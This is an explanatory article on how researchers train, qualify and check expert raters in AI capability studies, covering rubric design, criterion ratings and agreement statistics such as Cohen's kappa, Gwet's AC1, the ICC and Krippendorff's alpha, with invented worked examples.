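# Training and qualifying expert raters for studies of AI capability

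## What expert raters do in AI capability studies, and the three checks on them

An expert rater is a specialist whose scores serve as data in a study. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) need expert raters when no automatic test can answer a question about what a system can do, such as whether it could take over part of a nurse's work or whether a legal memo it wrote is fit to send to a client. The results can be no better than the scores, so researchers train their raters, test them before the study begins and check on them while it runs. Many of these methods come from educational testing, where teams of scorers have long marked essays and other open-ended answers.

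In a July 2022 study, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, gave 12 computer scientists written descriptions of 13 tasks from German and American occupational examinations. For each task, they answered the question "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out the task?" on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, or ticked "Don't know". They were instructed to count any technique whose abilities researchers had already demonstrated, even if it would need some preparation for the new use. Otherwise, they relied on what they knew of the field. The average answer was 35% for a manicure and 19% for chemical waving, a salon treatment that curls hair, according to Kalamova in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*.

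A figure like 35% is hard to interpret because the experts may all be overlooking the same thing about manicures. Two experts who ticked 25% may also have meant different things by it, and any of them might have ticked a different box a week later.

### Judging what AI could do, and grading what it has done

The OECD's experts were making capability judgements, which are ratings of whether, or how well, AI could do a task, made without seeing AI tested on it. In the best-known early example, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to about 700 occupations. Révai, Staneva and Baret point out in the opening chapter of the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) that Frey and Osborne did not report how much those researchers agreed with one another.

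Researchers still use this method. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, had 52 AI researchers and engineers use a five-point scale to rate how far current AI could automate 844 occupational tasks. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of which work tasks people could hand over to AI agents, starts from the 18,796 task statements in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and includes a blind human rating as a check on its scores. With that many tasks, rating each one takes far less work than trying each one out.

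In output grading, an expert scores work that an AI system has produced. A large example is GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI built to measure its own and other companies' models. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave professionals a request, the files that went with it and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank, some done by human professionals and the rest by AI systems. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because some models had styles that graders could recognise.

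Of these two kinds of rating, only a capability judgement can later be tested directly. If an expert thinks AI cannot do a manicure, someone can give a system the examination task and see whether it succeeds. An output grade can't be tested this way, because running the system again produces a second memo, which is no evidence about whether the grader was right about the first. Researchers can only compare the grader's score with that of somebody whose judgement they trust more.

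In practice, capability judgements and output grading overlap. Testing a capability judgement often ends in output grading, because somebody still has to decide whether the nails look good enough to pass. Capability judgements also go out of date. The 19% for chemical waving referred to the technology of mid-2022, so an expert who gives a higher figure today is not necessarily being inconsistent.

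### The rubric, the sets of examples and the three checks

Raters of either kind work from a rubric, the written rules that define each point on the rating scale. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of the task content of jobs, uses a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means that a current frontier language model with typical tools can do the task as stated, from start to finish, at a professional standard, and 0 means that it cannot do the task as stated. Without such wording, a rater has to guess whether "can do" includes a mediocre result or one that a person must finish.

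A criterion rating is the score that researchers treat as correct for a given example. It usually comes from people with more standing or more time than the ordinary rater. At Forum AI, a company that builds automated graders from expert judgement, a senior expert settles the label whenever the raters disagree about an item (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*). Although researchers treat it as correct, the criterion for an output grade is always somebody's considered opinion, and the criterion for a capability judgement usually is too, until someone runs the test.

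Researchers need three separate collections of examples:

- The training set has criterion ratings, and raters practise on it and get feedback.
- The qualification set also has criterion ratings, but the rater has never seen its examples. The rater's scores on it decide whether he or she may rate in the study.
- The study set holds the tasks or outputs whose ratings are the study's data.

For example, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main national survey of what American pupils know, gives its scorers a packet with separate practice and qualifying sets. According to NCES's *Training Packets* (2008), a page from the US statistics agency that runs the survey, the trainer gives the correct scores for a practice set and uses the papers for discussion, while on a qualifying set each scorer has to match the assigned scores individually.

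Researchers who have criterion ratings can run three checks on a rater. Criterion agreement is how closely the rater's scores match the criterion ratings. Intra-rater consistency is how closely one rater's scores for the same or similar examples match over time. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different raters' scores for the same example match. The invented scores below, on a scale from 1 to 5, show how much the results of these checks can differ. Three raters score five examples, then score them again some days later.

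| Example | Criterion rating | Rater A: first, again | Rater B: first, again | Rater C: first, again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

In the first round, raters B and C give identical scores on all five examples, so their inter-rater agreement is 100%. But both score every example one point too high, so their criterion agreement is 0%. Rater A matches the criterion on four of the five examples (80%) and agrees with B and C only on example 5, which A gets wrong. A researcher who looked only at inter-rater agreement would keep B and C and worry about A.

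In the second round, Rater B repeats every score, while Rater C repeats only two of the five. B is perfectly consistent and steadily lenient, meaning that B habitually scores higher than the criterion. (A rater who habitually scores lower is severe.) A researcher could correct B's scores by subtracting a point, but no fixed adjustment would correct C's, because they change between rounds.

### Baker and O'Neil's recommendations

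Eva Baker of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Harold O'Neil of the University of Southern California, both education researchers, give the fullest advice on applying these checks to AI capability studies. They wrote chapter 19 of the OECD's 2021 volume while the OECD was still planning its programme of AI assessments, and they discuss raters on pages 310 to 313.

Baker and O'Neil's advice draws on experience with scoring open-ended achievement tests and on ideas from a workshop in October 2020. They report no experiment in which one way of training raters beat another. Their experience also comes from a kind of output grading, since the scorer has a pupil's answer to read. The Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, defines a rubric as a framework for evaluating responses, and in its guidelines a response is a performance of some kind. An AI expert making a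 capability judgement has no performance to look at. The advice seems sensible for that case too, but applying it there is an extrapolation.

**Selection.** The chapter covers two groups of raters. The first decides whether the tasks are good enough for the study, because published tests have not always had a thorough review. For this group, Baker and O'Neil prefer people from the learning sciences to pure measurement specialists, who they suspect would arrive with favourite methods. The second group, AI experts, judges how well AI could do all or part of each task. For both groups, researchers should write down their selection criteria in advance, including expertise, time for the training and ratings, and willingness to give interviews afterwards and return for later rounds. Raters should know the subject and be able to do the study's tasks themselves. Their backgrounds should be mixed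 enough that the panel does not share one peculiar outlook. A study that spans several countries might use at least three raters from each.

"AI" is a vague thing to rate. Baker and O'Neil note that researchers could avoid expert ratings and run existing systems on the tasks instead. Those who want ratings can ask about particular systems or about current technology in general, and Baker and O'Neil suggest that asking about particular systems may produce more reliable judgements. Researchers who do this have to decide which systems to include and how to describe them. If they choose a standard set, they should also test whether prospective raters know and understand those systems.

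Raters should judge on a scale rather than answer yes or no. Baker and O'Neil suggest an overall judgement, from 1 to 4 or 1 to 6 for example, followed by scores for particular features of the task, such as how clear its wording is or how much prior knowledge it needs. Adding up feature scores to reach the overall judgement has turned out to be less useful. Baker and O'Neil also recommend keeping the rubric short, since long ones tire raters and lower agreement between them, and having a separate group of experts try it out before training starts.

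Raters need both **training and qualification**, preferably face to face. Baker and O'Neil say that the training examples must differ from those in the study, but that both must use the same rubric. They don't say that the qualification examples should also differ from the training examples, but the same reasoning applies. A rater who has already heard the right score for an example can pass by remembering it, so the researchers don't learn how that rater will score a new one. Baker and O'Neil set no pass mark.

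Baker and O'Neil name all three checks: a rater's agreement with a set of criterion ratings, the agreement of a rater's own ratings over time, and agreement between raters, which researchers usually express as the percentage of exact matches between pairs. They write that "In practice, the first two criteria are more important," but they don't rank those two against each other or drop the third. They don't immediately explain why the first two matter more, although the table above suggests a reason.

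Much of the field reports agreement among raters, the check that they put last. Shao and colleagues report that each expert had relevant credentials, at least two experts rated every task independently, and further reviews kept the standard deviation of a task's ratings to 1 or less. They also report an agreement coefficient of 0.539 for the capability ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These quality controls compare the experts with one another, not with a criterion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, likewise calls for developers to give some indication of how well human graders agreed, along with the graders' qualifications and any training. This information is useful, but high agreement alone would not have exposed raters B and C.

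Raters should see the examples in random order, with some ("probably three") repeated to check whether each rater is consistent. It is unclear whether this means repeating three examples or showing one example three times. Researchers also need some control over how fast raters work. Baker and O'Neil recall that some raters of A-level papers, the English school-leaving exams, rushed through them all in one sitting, although their instructions set a number for each day.

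Raters should enter their scores into a system that computes agreement immediately. If agreement is low, a leader can then go through the ratings with the group, using the criterion cases to explain where raters made mistakes.

**Raters should get no opportunity to discuss their scores and change them.** Baker and O'Neil warn that discussion usually ends in a "socially defined rating" that may be peculiar to the people in the room, which undermines the validity of the process. This rule forbids a natural way of dealing with disagreement, and the OECD itself later built group discussion into its expert studies.

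Some trainees will not qualify, so researchers should train more raters than they need and, ideally, give those who fail other work on the project, such as compiling and summarising information. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) used seven human reviewers to grade AI outputs. Each scored roughly 400 items in each of two rounds, and the researchers compared their scores with a gold standard, another name for criterion ratings. Overall agreement ranged from 69.5% to 82.0%, and the researchers left the reviewer with the lowest agreement out of the final panel. That reviewer's agreement was 69.9% in the first round and 69.0% in the second. Another reviewer started lower, at 68.3%, but rose to 76.1%, so checking only the first round would have identified the wrong reviewer as the weakest.

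## How agreement is calculated

Criterion agreement, intra-rater consistency and inter-rater agreement all compare sets of scores for the same examples, so researchers can use much the same statistics for all three. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022) warn in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that agreement in a single dataset can be labelled anything from "poor" to "almost perfect", depending on the coefficient. Researchers who want to defend their rating method could therefore choose the coefficient that makes it look best.

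### Exact and adjacent agreement

Exact agreement is the share of examples on which two sets of scores are identical. Adjacent agreement is the share on which they differ by at most one point. With three or more raters, researchers usually calculate agreement for each pair and average the results.

These percentages suit the check against criterion ratings because they show directly how often a rater gives the right score. Adjacent agreement needs care, though. In the first round of the invented scores above, it is 100% for both Rater A and Rater B, even though B never matches the criterion. Researchers can catch this by reporting the average signed difference between a rater's scores and the criterion, which is +0.2 points for A and +1 for B.

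Raters also agree more often by chance on a shorter scale. Two people who picked scores at random would match exactly 25% of the time on a scale from 1 to 4 and 17% of the time on a scale from 1 to 6. They would be within one point of each other 63% of the time on the 4-point scale and 44% of the time on the 6-point scale.

### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raters who share a habit of favoring one answer can agree on most tasks without looking at them. Suppose two experts each answer "AI can do it" for 90% of tasks, each choosing those tasks at random. Both say yes to 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and no to 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82%.

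The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here means the agreement two raters would reach if each kept the same proportions of yes and no but answered independently of the other. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. Here are two pairs of experts who each agree on 82 of 100 tasks:

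| Each expert says yes to | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tasks | 81 | 1 | 18 | 82% | 0 |
| 50 tasks | 41 | 41 | 18 | 50% | 0.64 |

The second pair has covered 0.64 of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The first pair has covered none of it.

Kappa is suited to measuring agreement between two raters who sort examples into categories, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups. Its weakness is that it depends on how common each answer is, as well as on the raters' accuracy. For example, two experts who each judge correctly whether AI can do a task 95% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, agree on 90.5% of tasks however many of them AI can do. But their kappa is 0.81 if AI can do half the tasks, 0.61 if it can do 90%, and 0.45 if it can do 95%. Kappa can therefore fall as AI systems improve, even if the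 experts remain just as accurate.

In extreme cases, kappa can be zero or negative even when raters agree on almost everything. Two raters in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and all 14 for another, and kappa was 0.00 for both. If every score for the second attribute was the same, the formula divides zero by zero. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case in which agreement is high and kappa is negative. This happens, for example, if two experts both say yes to 90 of 100 tasks and each says no to some of the other ten, but never to the same one.

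Some statisticians therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes/no ratings, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of yes answers. It shrinks as the answers become more lopsided. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that kappa's problem becomes evident once one answer accounts for more than about 60% of cases, while AC1 stays close to the observed agreement.

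But AC1 can be far too high. For the two experts who answered at random, it is 0.78, and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which sets chance at 50% for any yes/no question, is 0.64. The right value for that pair is 0, which is what kappa gives. Scale AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data, notes in its guide to these statistics that a flat 50% is plausible for conference reviewers who judge papers purely on content, but not for reviewers who have an acceptance rate in mind. AI experts may well have something like an acceptance rate in mind, since some are optimists about the technology and others are sceptics.

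One correction can show agreement rising while the other shows it falling. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four AI systems' readings of company filings under two rules about which documents to include. Switching from one rule to the other raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.822 to 0.834 but lowered AC1 from 0.912 to 0.906.

It seems best to report the raw percentage alongside any corrected figure, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does for AI graders. For yes/no ratings, researchers can also report the counts. In the first row of the table above, for example, each expert said no ten times, but they both said no to the same task only once.

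### Weighted kappa

On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa makes no distinction between a miss of one point and a miss of four. Weighted kappa gives larger misses more weight:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, the disagreement on an example is the number of points between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

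Rater B shows how much this can change. The ordinary kappa between B and the criterion is −0.25. With quadratic weights, B's average disagreement is 1, because every score is one point off. If someone paired B's scores with the criterion ratings at random, the average would be 3.08. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.08, or 0.68, a respectable figure for a rater who has got every example wrong. (Rater A's figures are 0.74 and 0.91.)

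Weighting is still reasonable where one-point misses do little harm. In the geospatial study, raters disagreed most about how easy models were to access and deploy, but always between levels 2 and 3, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.91. Comparing linear and quadratic weights can also help show how large the misses were. For one set of counts in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI systems that extract legal reasoning, kappa was 0.91 with linear weights but 0.85 with quadratic ones, which suggests that a few of the misses were large.

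Weighted kappa works for any two sets of ordered scores, so it can be used to compare a rater's scores with the criterion scores or a rater's first scores with their later ones. Researchers should state which weights they used and report exact agreement alongside kappa.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the examples. Ten Hove and colleagues divide the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, into three parts. Call the part due to differences between examples T, the part due to some raters being more severe than others R, and everything else E. E includes random error and a rater's quirks about particular examples. For a single rater,

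ICC = T / (T + R + E)

This is the absolute-agreement form, in which differences in severity count as error. The consistency form leaves R out, so two raters who always differ by exactly one point get a perfect 1. If the study will use the average of k raters' scores, researchers divide the error terms by k. With invented values of T = 0.6, R = 0.2 and E = 0.4, the same ratings give four different answers:

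| | One rater | Average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Consistency | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The right form depends on what the study does with the scores. Steady differences in severity between raters may do little harm if researchers only want to rank examples, but researchers who compare scores with a fixed cut-off need absolute agreement, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains. A statement like "experts put AI's chance of doing this task at 35%" also depends on the absolute level of the scores. Even for ranking, the consistency form is safe only if the same raters score every example. Otherwise, one memo may rank below another because a stricter rater scored it. In that case, ten Hove and colleagues add some or all of R back into the error.

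Despite its name, the consistency form of the intraclass correlation coefficient has little to do with whether a rater scores consistently over time. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) recommends always using the absolute-agreement form to compare a rater's first and second scores. A rater who becomes a point more lenient between rounds has changed, even if the ranking stays the same.

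The choice between the ICC for one rater and the ICC for an average needs equal care. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters graded AI answers to patients' questions about spinal surgery. For the answers' quality, the ICC was 0.52 for one rater and 0.77 for the average of three. For relevance, it was 0.15 and 0.35, and reaching 0.75 would require averaging the ratings of 17 raters. The higher figure in each pair is valid only if the study uses the averaged ratings. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the raters share, so the average of raters B and C in their first round is still one point too high.

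### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha is useful when there are several raters and some scores are missing. Like weighted kappa, it is 1 minus a ratio of disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (disagreement within examples / disagreement across all scores)

The ratio divides the average disagreement between two scores for the same example by the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole collection. Because it compares pairs of scores, alpha is a sensible choice for measuring inter-rater agreement in a large panel where each expert sees only some of the tasks. Researchers choose a measure of disagreement to suit unordered categories, ordered categories or numbers.

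Missing scores can still distort measured agreement. For example, if the OECD's experts ticked "Don't know" mainly for the tasks they found hard, the remaining scores come mostly from easier tasks, and agreement on those is probably higher than it would have been on all the tasks.

### Why similar examples lower the coefficients

Suppose two raters score ten examples, agree exactly on six and differ by one point on the other four. Their exact agreement is 60% and their adjacent agreement is 100%. If their 20 scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, alpha (with squared differences) is 0.905. If half the scores are 3s and half are 4s, alpha is 0.24. The raters disagree by the same amount in both cases, but alpha is lower in the second because their scores vary much less from example to example.

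Almost the same thing happened in a German study of tools that predict experts' ratings of counselling sessions. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026), four experts divided up 53 sessions in which medical students talked to an actor playing a parent with doubts about vaccination. To check calibration, all four experts rated five of the sessions and two rated a sixth. On a five-point scale, pairs of experts gave the same overall score 42% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time, but alpha was only 0.24. Hallmen and André attribute the low alpha to the small spread in the six sessions.

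In another part of the study, four school counsellors all rated 24 practice conversations between student teachers and parents. Exact agreement was 47% and within-one agreement was 97%, only slightly higher than before. Alpha was 0.52. The narrow range is a good explanation for the gap, although chance may have contributed because the first set had only six sessions.

The ICC has the same problem. If T in the invented example above falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and the errors stay the same, the ICC for one rater falls from 0.50 to 0.14. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) show how large this effect can be, using real reviews of 2,076 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The ICC for one reviewer was 0.34 across all the applications. When they kept only the best-scoring applications, it was exactly zero for any share below 69%. They were responding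 to a study that had found zero agreement on 25 proposals, all of which had won funding. Other writers had used that study as evidence that peer review is arbitrary. The 2021 analysis probably overstates the effect, because it selected the best applications using the same scores that went into the ICC. Selecting on true quality, if anyone could measure it, would lower the ICC less.

A wide range of answer quality can make raters look more reliable in the same way. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (Zhang, 2026), nine experts graded 60 answers, 20 each from a specialised chatbot, a general one and standard health leaflets. The ICC for one rater's overall score was 0.93, but it was lower within each group of 20. The experts could tell the three sources apart more reliably than they could tell one good chatbot answer from another. A researcher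 comparing two similar AI systems should therefore give more weight to the lower figures.

A narrow range of scores can lower a coefficient, but it doesn't explain every low one. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* found that a narrow range explained about 13% of the reduction in agreement for one kind of research rating of employees, and practically none for ratings that employers collected for administrative purposes. Researchers can show how the scores were distributed so that readers can judge whether the range was a factor. When they choose examples for a check, they should include some from every part of the scale that the study will use.

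### Small samples and verbal labels

A rater who matches the criterion on 8 of 10 examples has 80% agreement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. This interval is the range of underlying agreement rates reasonably compatible with the result. With 80 matches out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. Ten examples are too few to distinguish an excellent rater from one who agrees with the criterion about half the time, which is a problem for any pass mark.

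For kappa, alpha and the ICC, researchers often get a confidence interval by bootstrapping. They draw examples at random from their data, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set of the original size. Then they recalculate the coefficient, repeat the process thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results. They have to keep all the raters' scores for an example together, as *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* did with 132 answers to dental questions and 5,000 repetitions. Bootstrapping can't make up for a very small sample, because redrawing from six sessions, for example, adds no new data.

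Rating more examples can make the ICC estimate more precise. In Erosheva and colleagues' data, 2,076 applications gave an ICC of 0.34, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.37. A second funder's 72 applications gave a similar ICC of 0.37, but the interval was wider, from 0.22 to 0.52. As a rule of thumb, Koo and Li suggest using at least 30 varied examples and three raters.

Researchers often describe coefficients in words. On a common scale for kappa, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate", 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". On Koo and Li's scale for the ICC, 0.5 to 0.75 is "moderate" and 0.75 to 0.9 is "good". On Cicchetti's scale, "good" starts at 0.6 and "excellent" at 0.75. The average of three reviewers in the grant data had an ICC of 0.61, which is "good" on Cicchetti's scale and "moderate" on Koo and Li's.

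These boundaries are conventions, and a study's quality doesn't change abruptly at 0.6. The labels also don't carry over from one coefficient to another. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1. An overall label can also hide low agreement on a particular criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), an AI grader's kappa with a human consensus was 0.56 ("moderate") overall but only 0.34 on one of the seven criteria.

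Koo and Li say there is no standard value for acceptable reliability. They offer their own labels for levels of reliability, but apply them to the whole confidence interval instead of the single estimate. It is more useful to ask whether errors of the size observed could change the study's conclusion. A panel may be reliable enough to show that AI can do most of a set of tasks but much too unreliable to show that one model is slightly better than another.

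| Question | Statistic to report | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rater give the right score? | Exact and adjacent agreement with the criterion, and the average signed difference | Adjacent agreement can be 100% for a rater who is always one point off |
| Does the rater give the same score again? | Exact agreement on repeated examples, with weighted kappa or an absolute-agreement ICC | A rater who repeats the same mistakes gets a perfect result |
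| Do two raters agree on yes or no? | The four counts, percentage agreement and kappa | Percentage agreement is high, and kappa low, when nearly every answer is the same |
| Do two raters give similar scores on a scale? | Weighted kappa, naming the weights, and exact agreement | Weighted kappa can be high when no scores match |
| Can readers rely on the level of the scores? | Absolute-agreement ICC, for one rater or for the average, whichever the study uses | It falls when the examples are alike, and shared errors don't lower it |
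| Do raters put examples in the same order? | Consistency ICC | Differences in severity disappear from view |
| Does a large panel agree when some scores are missing? | Krippendorff's alpha, with the distribution of scores | It falls when the examples are alike, and the missing scores may be the hard cases |

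## Writing the rubric and setting the criterion ratings

High agreement with the criterion ratings means little if those ratings are wrong. Experts can't set them until they know what each point on the scale means, so researchers write the rubric first. They usually have to revise it later, because vague wording tends to show up only when somebody scores a real example. Trying to perfect a rubric before then can be a waste of time, according to the MET project's *Pre-Scoring Video To Clarify Expectations For Effective Teaching* (2014), a guide for American school systems that send observers into classrooms to rate teaching.

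### The overall judgement and the sub-scores

Baker and O'Neil's advice to ask for an overall rating before any sub-scores has some experimental support. In *The Effect of Scoring Order* (Singer and LeMahieu, 2011), trained teachers scored the same 257 school essays on a six-point scale. The overall score averaged 2.79 when teachers gave only that score, 2.77 when they gave it before scoring six features, such as organisation and word choice, and 3.00 when they gave it after scoring the features.

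Singer and LeMahieu suggest that teachers who score the features first keep looking for evidence of achievement and give the writer the benefit of the doubt each time. An AI expert's ratings might rise in the same way after the expert has noted that a task is clearly worded, logical and requires little background knowledge. Only six teachers scored the features first, and the experiment doesn't show that the lower average is more accurate. But it does show that the order can change the scores without reducing agreement between raters. In both orders, pairs of teachers were within one point of each other about 95% of the time.

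Another reason Baker and O'Neil give for keeping rubrics short is that scores for separate elements tend to rise and fall together. If two sub-scores nearly always match, the second takes time to assign and adds almost no information.

The layout of a rubric may be part of the reason raters give similar scores on different criteria. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, studied a writing test in Western Australia whose rubric was a grid, with matching levels for every element. A pupil reached level 2 for form by writing a story with a beginning and a complication, and level 2 for organisation by connecting two or more ideas. Almost any story with a beginning and a complication connects two ideas, so pupils got credit twice for the same achievement. A grid can also force raters to choose among more levels than they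 can tell apart, and they may then rely on their general impression of the writing. Humphry and Heldsinger report that a rubric without the grid greatly reduced the problem.

Raters may be more accurate and consistent when a rubric has fewer elements, but the evidence is mixed. Gaugler and Thornton (1989), in *Number of Assessment Center Dimensions as a Determinant of Assessor Accuracy*, trained 131 students to rate people in a simulated job assessment on three, six or nine qualities. Students with few qualities to rate were more accurate. Paravattil and Wilby (2019), in *Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment*, review two experiments in which raters watched recordings of medical encounters and scored either two or seven aspects of them. In both, the raters who scored two aspects agreed more with one another. In a third experiment in the review, however, raters were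 no more accurate with a 20-item checklist than with a 40-item one.

The number of qualities a rater must weigh at once therefore seems to matter more than the length of the form. These raters were all watching people perform, whereas an AI expert can reread a task description, so extra qualities may do less harm in capability judgements. Even so, two or three sub-scores seem a sensible place to start.

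### Trying the rubric out

The people who wrote a rubric know what they meant by it, so they have trouble seeing where it is unclear. The separate group of experts that Baker and O'Neil recommend should try it on about two examples at a time. The experts score independently, compare their scores and notes, and discuss the differences. The researchers then revise the rubric and give the group another small set. Discussion does no harm at this stage because the scores will not be used as data.

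Suppose two experts rate the task "book a follow-up appointment for a patient". One assumes the AI system can open the clinic's calendar and gives the task 4 out of 4. The other assumes it can't and gives the task 2. They may agree completely about what AI can do and differ only about which tools this system has, so the rubric needs a line listing those tools.

Some experts should think aloud while they score. This can reveal that two people gave the same rating for incompatible reasons. Researchers can also use the trials to decide whether raters should score each element as they go or take notes and score everything at the end. Baker and O'Neil think scoring at the end can help raters use the scale consistently across elements. Once the wording is settled, researchers can time a trial run and use the result to set a time limit for each task.

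The MET project warns that even small changes in wording can alter how people interpret a rubric, so revising a rubric later may require experts to rescore examples that already have criterion ratings.

### Where criterion ratings come from

Researchers can set criterion ratings by asking a committee, combining independent scores statistically, or having a senior expert settle disputes. For capability judgements, they can also test a real AI system.

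*What It Looks Like* (McClellan, 2013) describes how committees rate videos of school lessons. Two experienced observers score a video separately and note the evidence. They then compare scores, settle their differences and write down their reasons. Usually at least one other team scores the same video before anyone uses it to train or test observers.

Setting criterion ratings takes a lot of expert time. McClellan roughly estimates 12 person-hours for each lesson-length video, or 1,800 hours for the 150 videos that a rubric with ten elements and four levels might need. According to the MET project, Colorado paid 13 scorers a stipend of $2,750 each and scored about 12 videos a year, which is about $3,000 a video before travel and staff costs. Rating a one-paragraph task description would take much less time, but rating long AI outputs might not. Three experts grading one GDPval comparison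 would spend more than three hours on it between them before discussing it.

Discussion can also lead a committee to agree on the wrong score. One of the scorers McClellan interviewed said that people who work together for a while tend to agree, and suggested mixing up the groups. Baker and O'Neil's worry about discussion among study raters applies to committees too. McClellan says that organisers may need to consider removing a member who regularly holds out against the others. That person may be ignoring the rubric, but may also be the only one who is right. Researchers should at least keep everyone's original scores to see how much the discussion changed the result.

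Combining independent scores avoids meetings and social pressure. Researchers can take the majority, the median or the average, or use a statistical model that gives more weight to experts who seem more reliable. If three experts each judge 80% of yes/no cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but only 80% if they all make the same mistakes.

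A vote can also discard something that only one expert noticed. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retinal specialists graded nearly 2,000 photographs for diabetic eye disease, then discussed every photograph on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus. Individually, they had detected between 74% and 82% of the cases they later agreed were moderate or worse. Their majority vote detected 88%. The vote missed nearly one in eight of those cases even though its overall agreement with the consensus was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.91.

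The discussion also revealed that some specialists had been defining a related condition more broadly than the study's protocol did. These results favour discussion, but Krause and colleagues measured the vote against a consensus of the same three people, so they could not tell how often the consensus was wrong.

Adjudication by a senior expert takes less expert time than a full committee because the senior expert reviews only disputed cases. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), a senior specialist set the grade only if the other specialists still disagreed after grading an image three times. The researchers also left disputes between "no disease" and "mild disease" unresolved, to save time for cases serious enough to refer. AI researchers could likewise leave disagreements unresolved when they would not affect the study's conclusions.

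When one senior expert settles disagreements, that person's quirks become the standard for the hardest cases. The MET project warns that a single expert may overlook evidence or miss a distinction in the rubric. Cases that the ordinary experts agree on but get wrong never reach the senior expert. Sending the senior expert a random sample of undisputed cases would give some idea of how common these errors are.

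### Testing the judgement against a real system

A capability judgement is an opinion whether it comes from a committee, a vote or a senior expert. In another chapter of the OECD's 2021 volume, David Dorsey and Scott Oppler of the Human Resources Research Organization, a US research body, write that consistency is necessary but "not enough to establish validity". To show that the judgements are valid, researchers must compare them with how AI systems perform the same activities in the occupations being judged.

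Dorsey and Oppler's own plan shows why researchers often stop short of this. They consider choosing one occupation from each of 16 career clusters and having experts judge whether AI could answer the questions on its certification exam. At 160 questions an exam, that makes 2,560 judgements, and the plan includes no separate check of whether they are correct. Dorsey and Oppler say testing could be expensive in occupations where AI is new. They suggest including several occupations where automated systems are already spreading, then comparing judgements about those with judgements about the rest.

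That would be cheaper, but it would test the experts on tasks where AI's successes are easiest to see. Experts could do well on those and still be badly wrong about tasks that nobody has tried to automate. A random sample of tasks would be a better check where researchers can afford it. Testing 100 of the 2,560 questions would measure the experts' accuracy to within about ten percentage points. The OECD later made a similar comparison with GPT-3.5, one of OpenAI's language models.

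Researchers can sometimes use existing results instead of running new tests. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* explores using existing direct evaluations of AI systems alongside expert judgement. These evaluations are useful only if they cover something close enough to the task in question.

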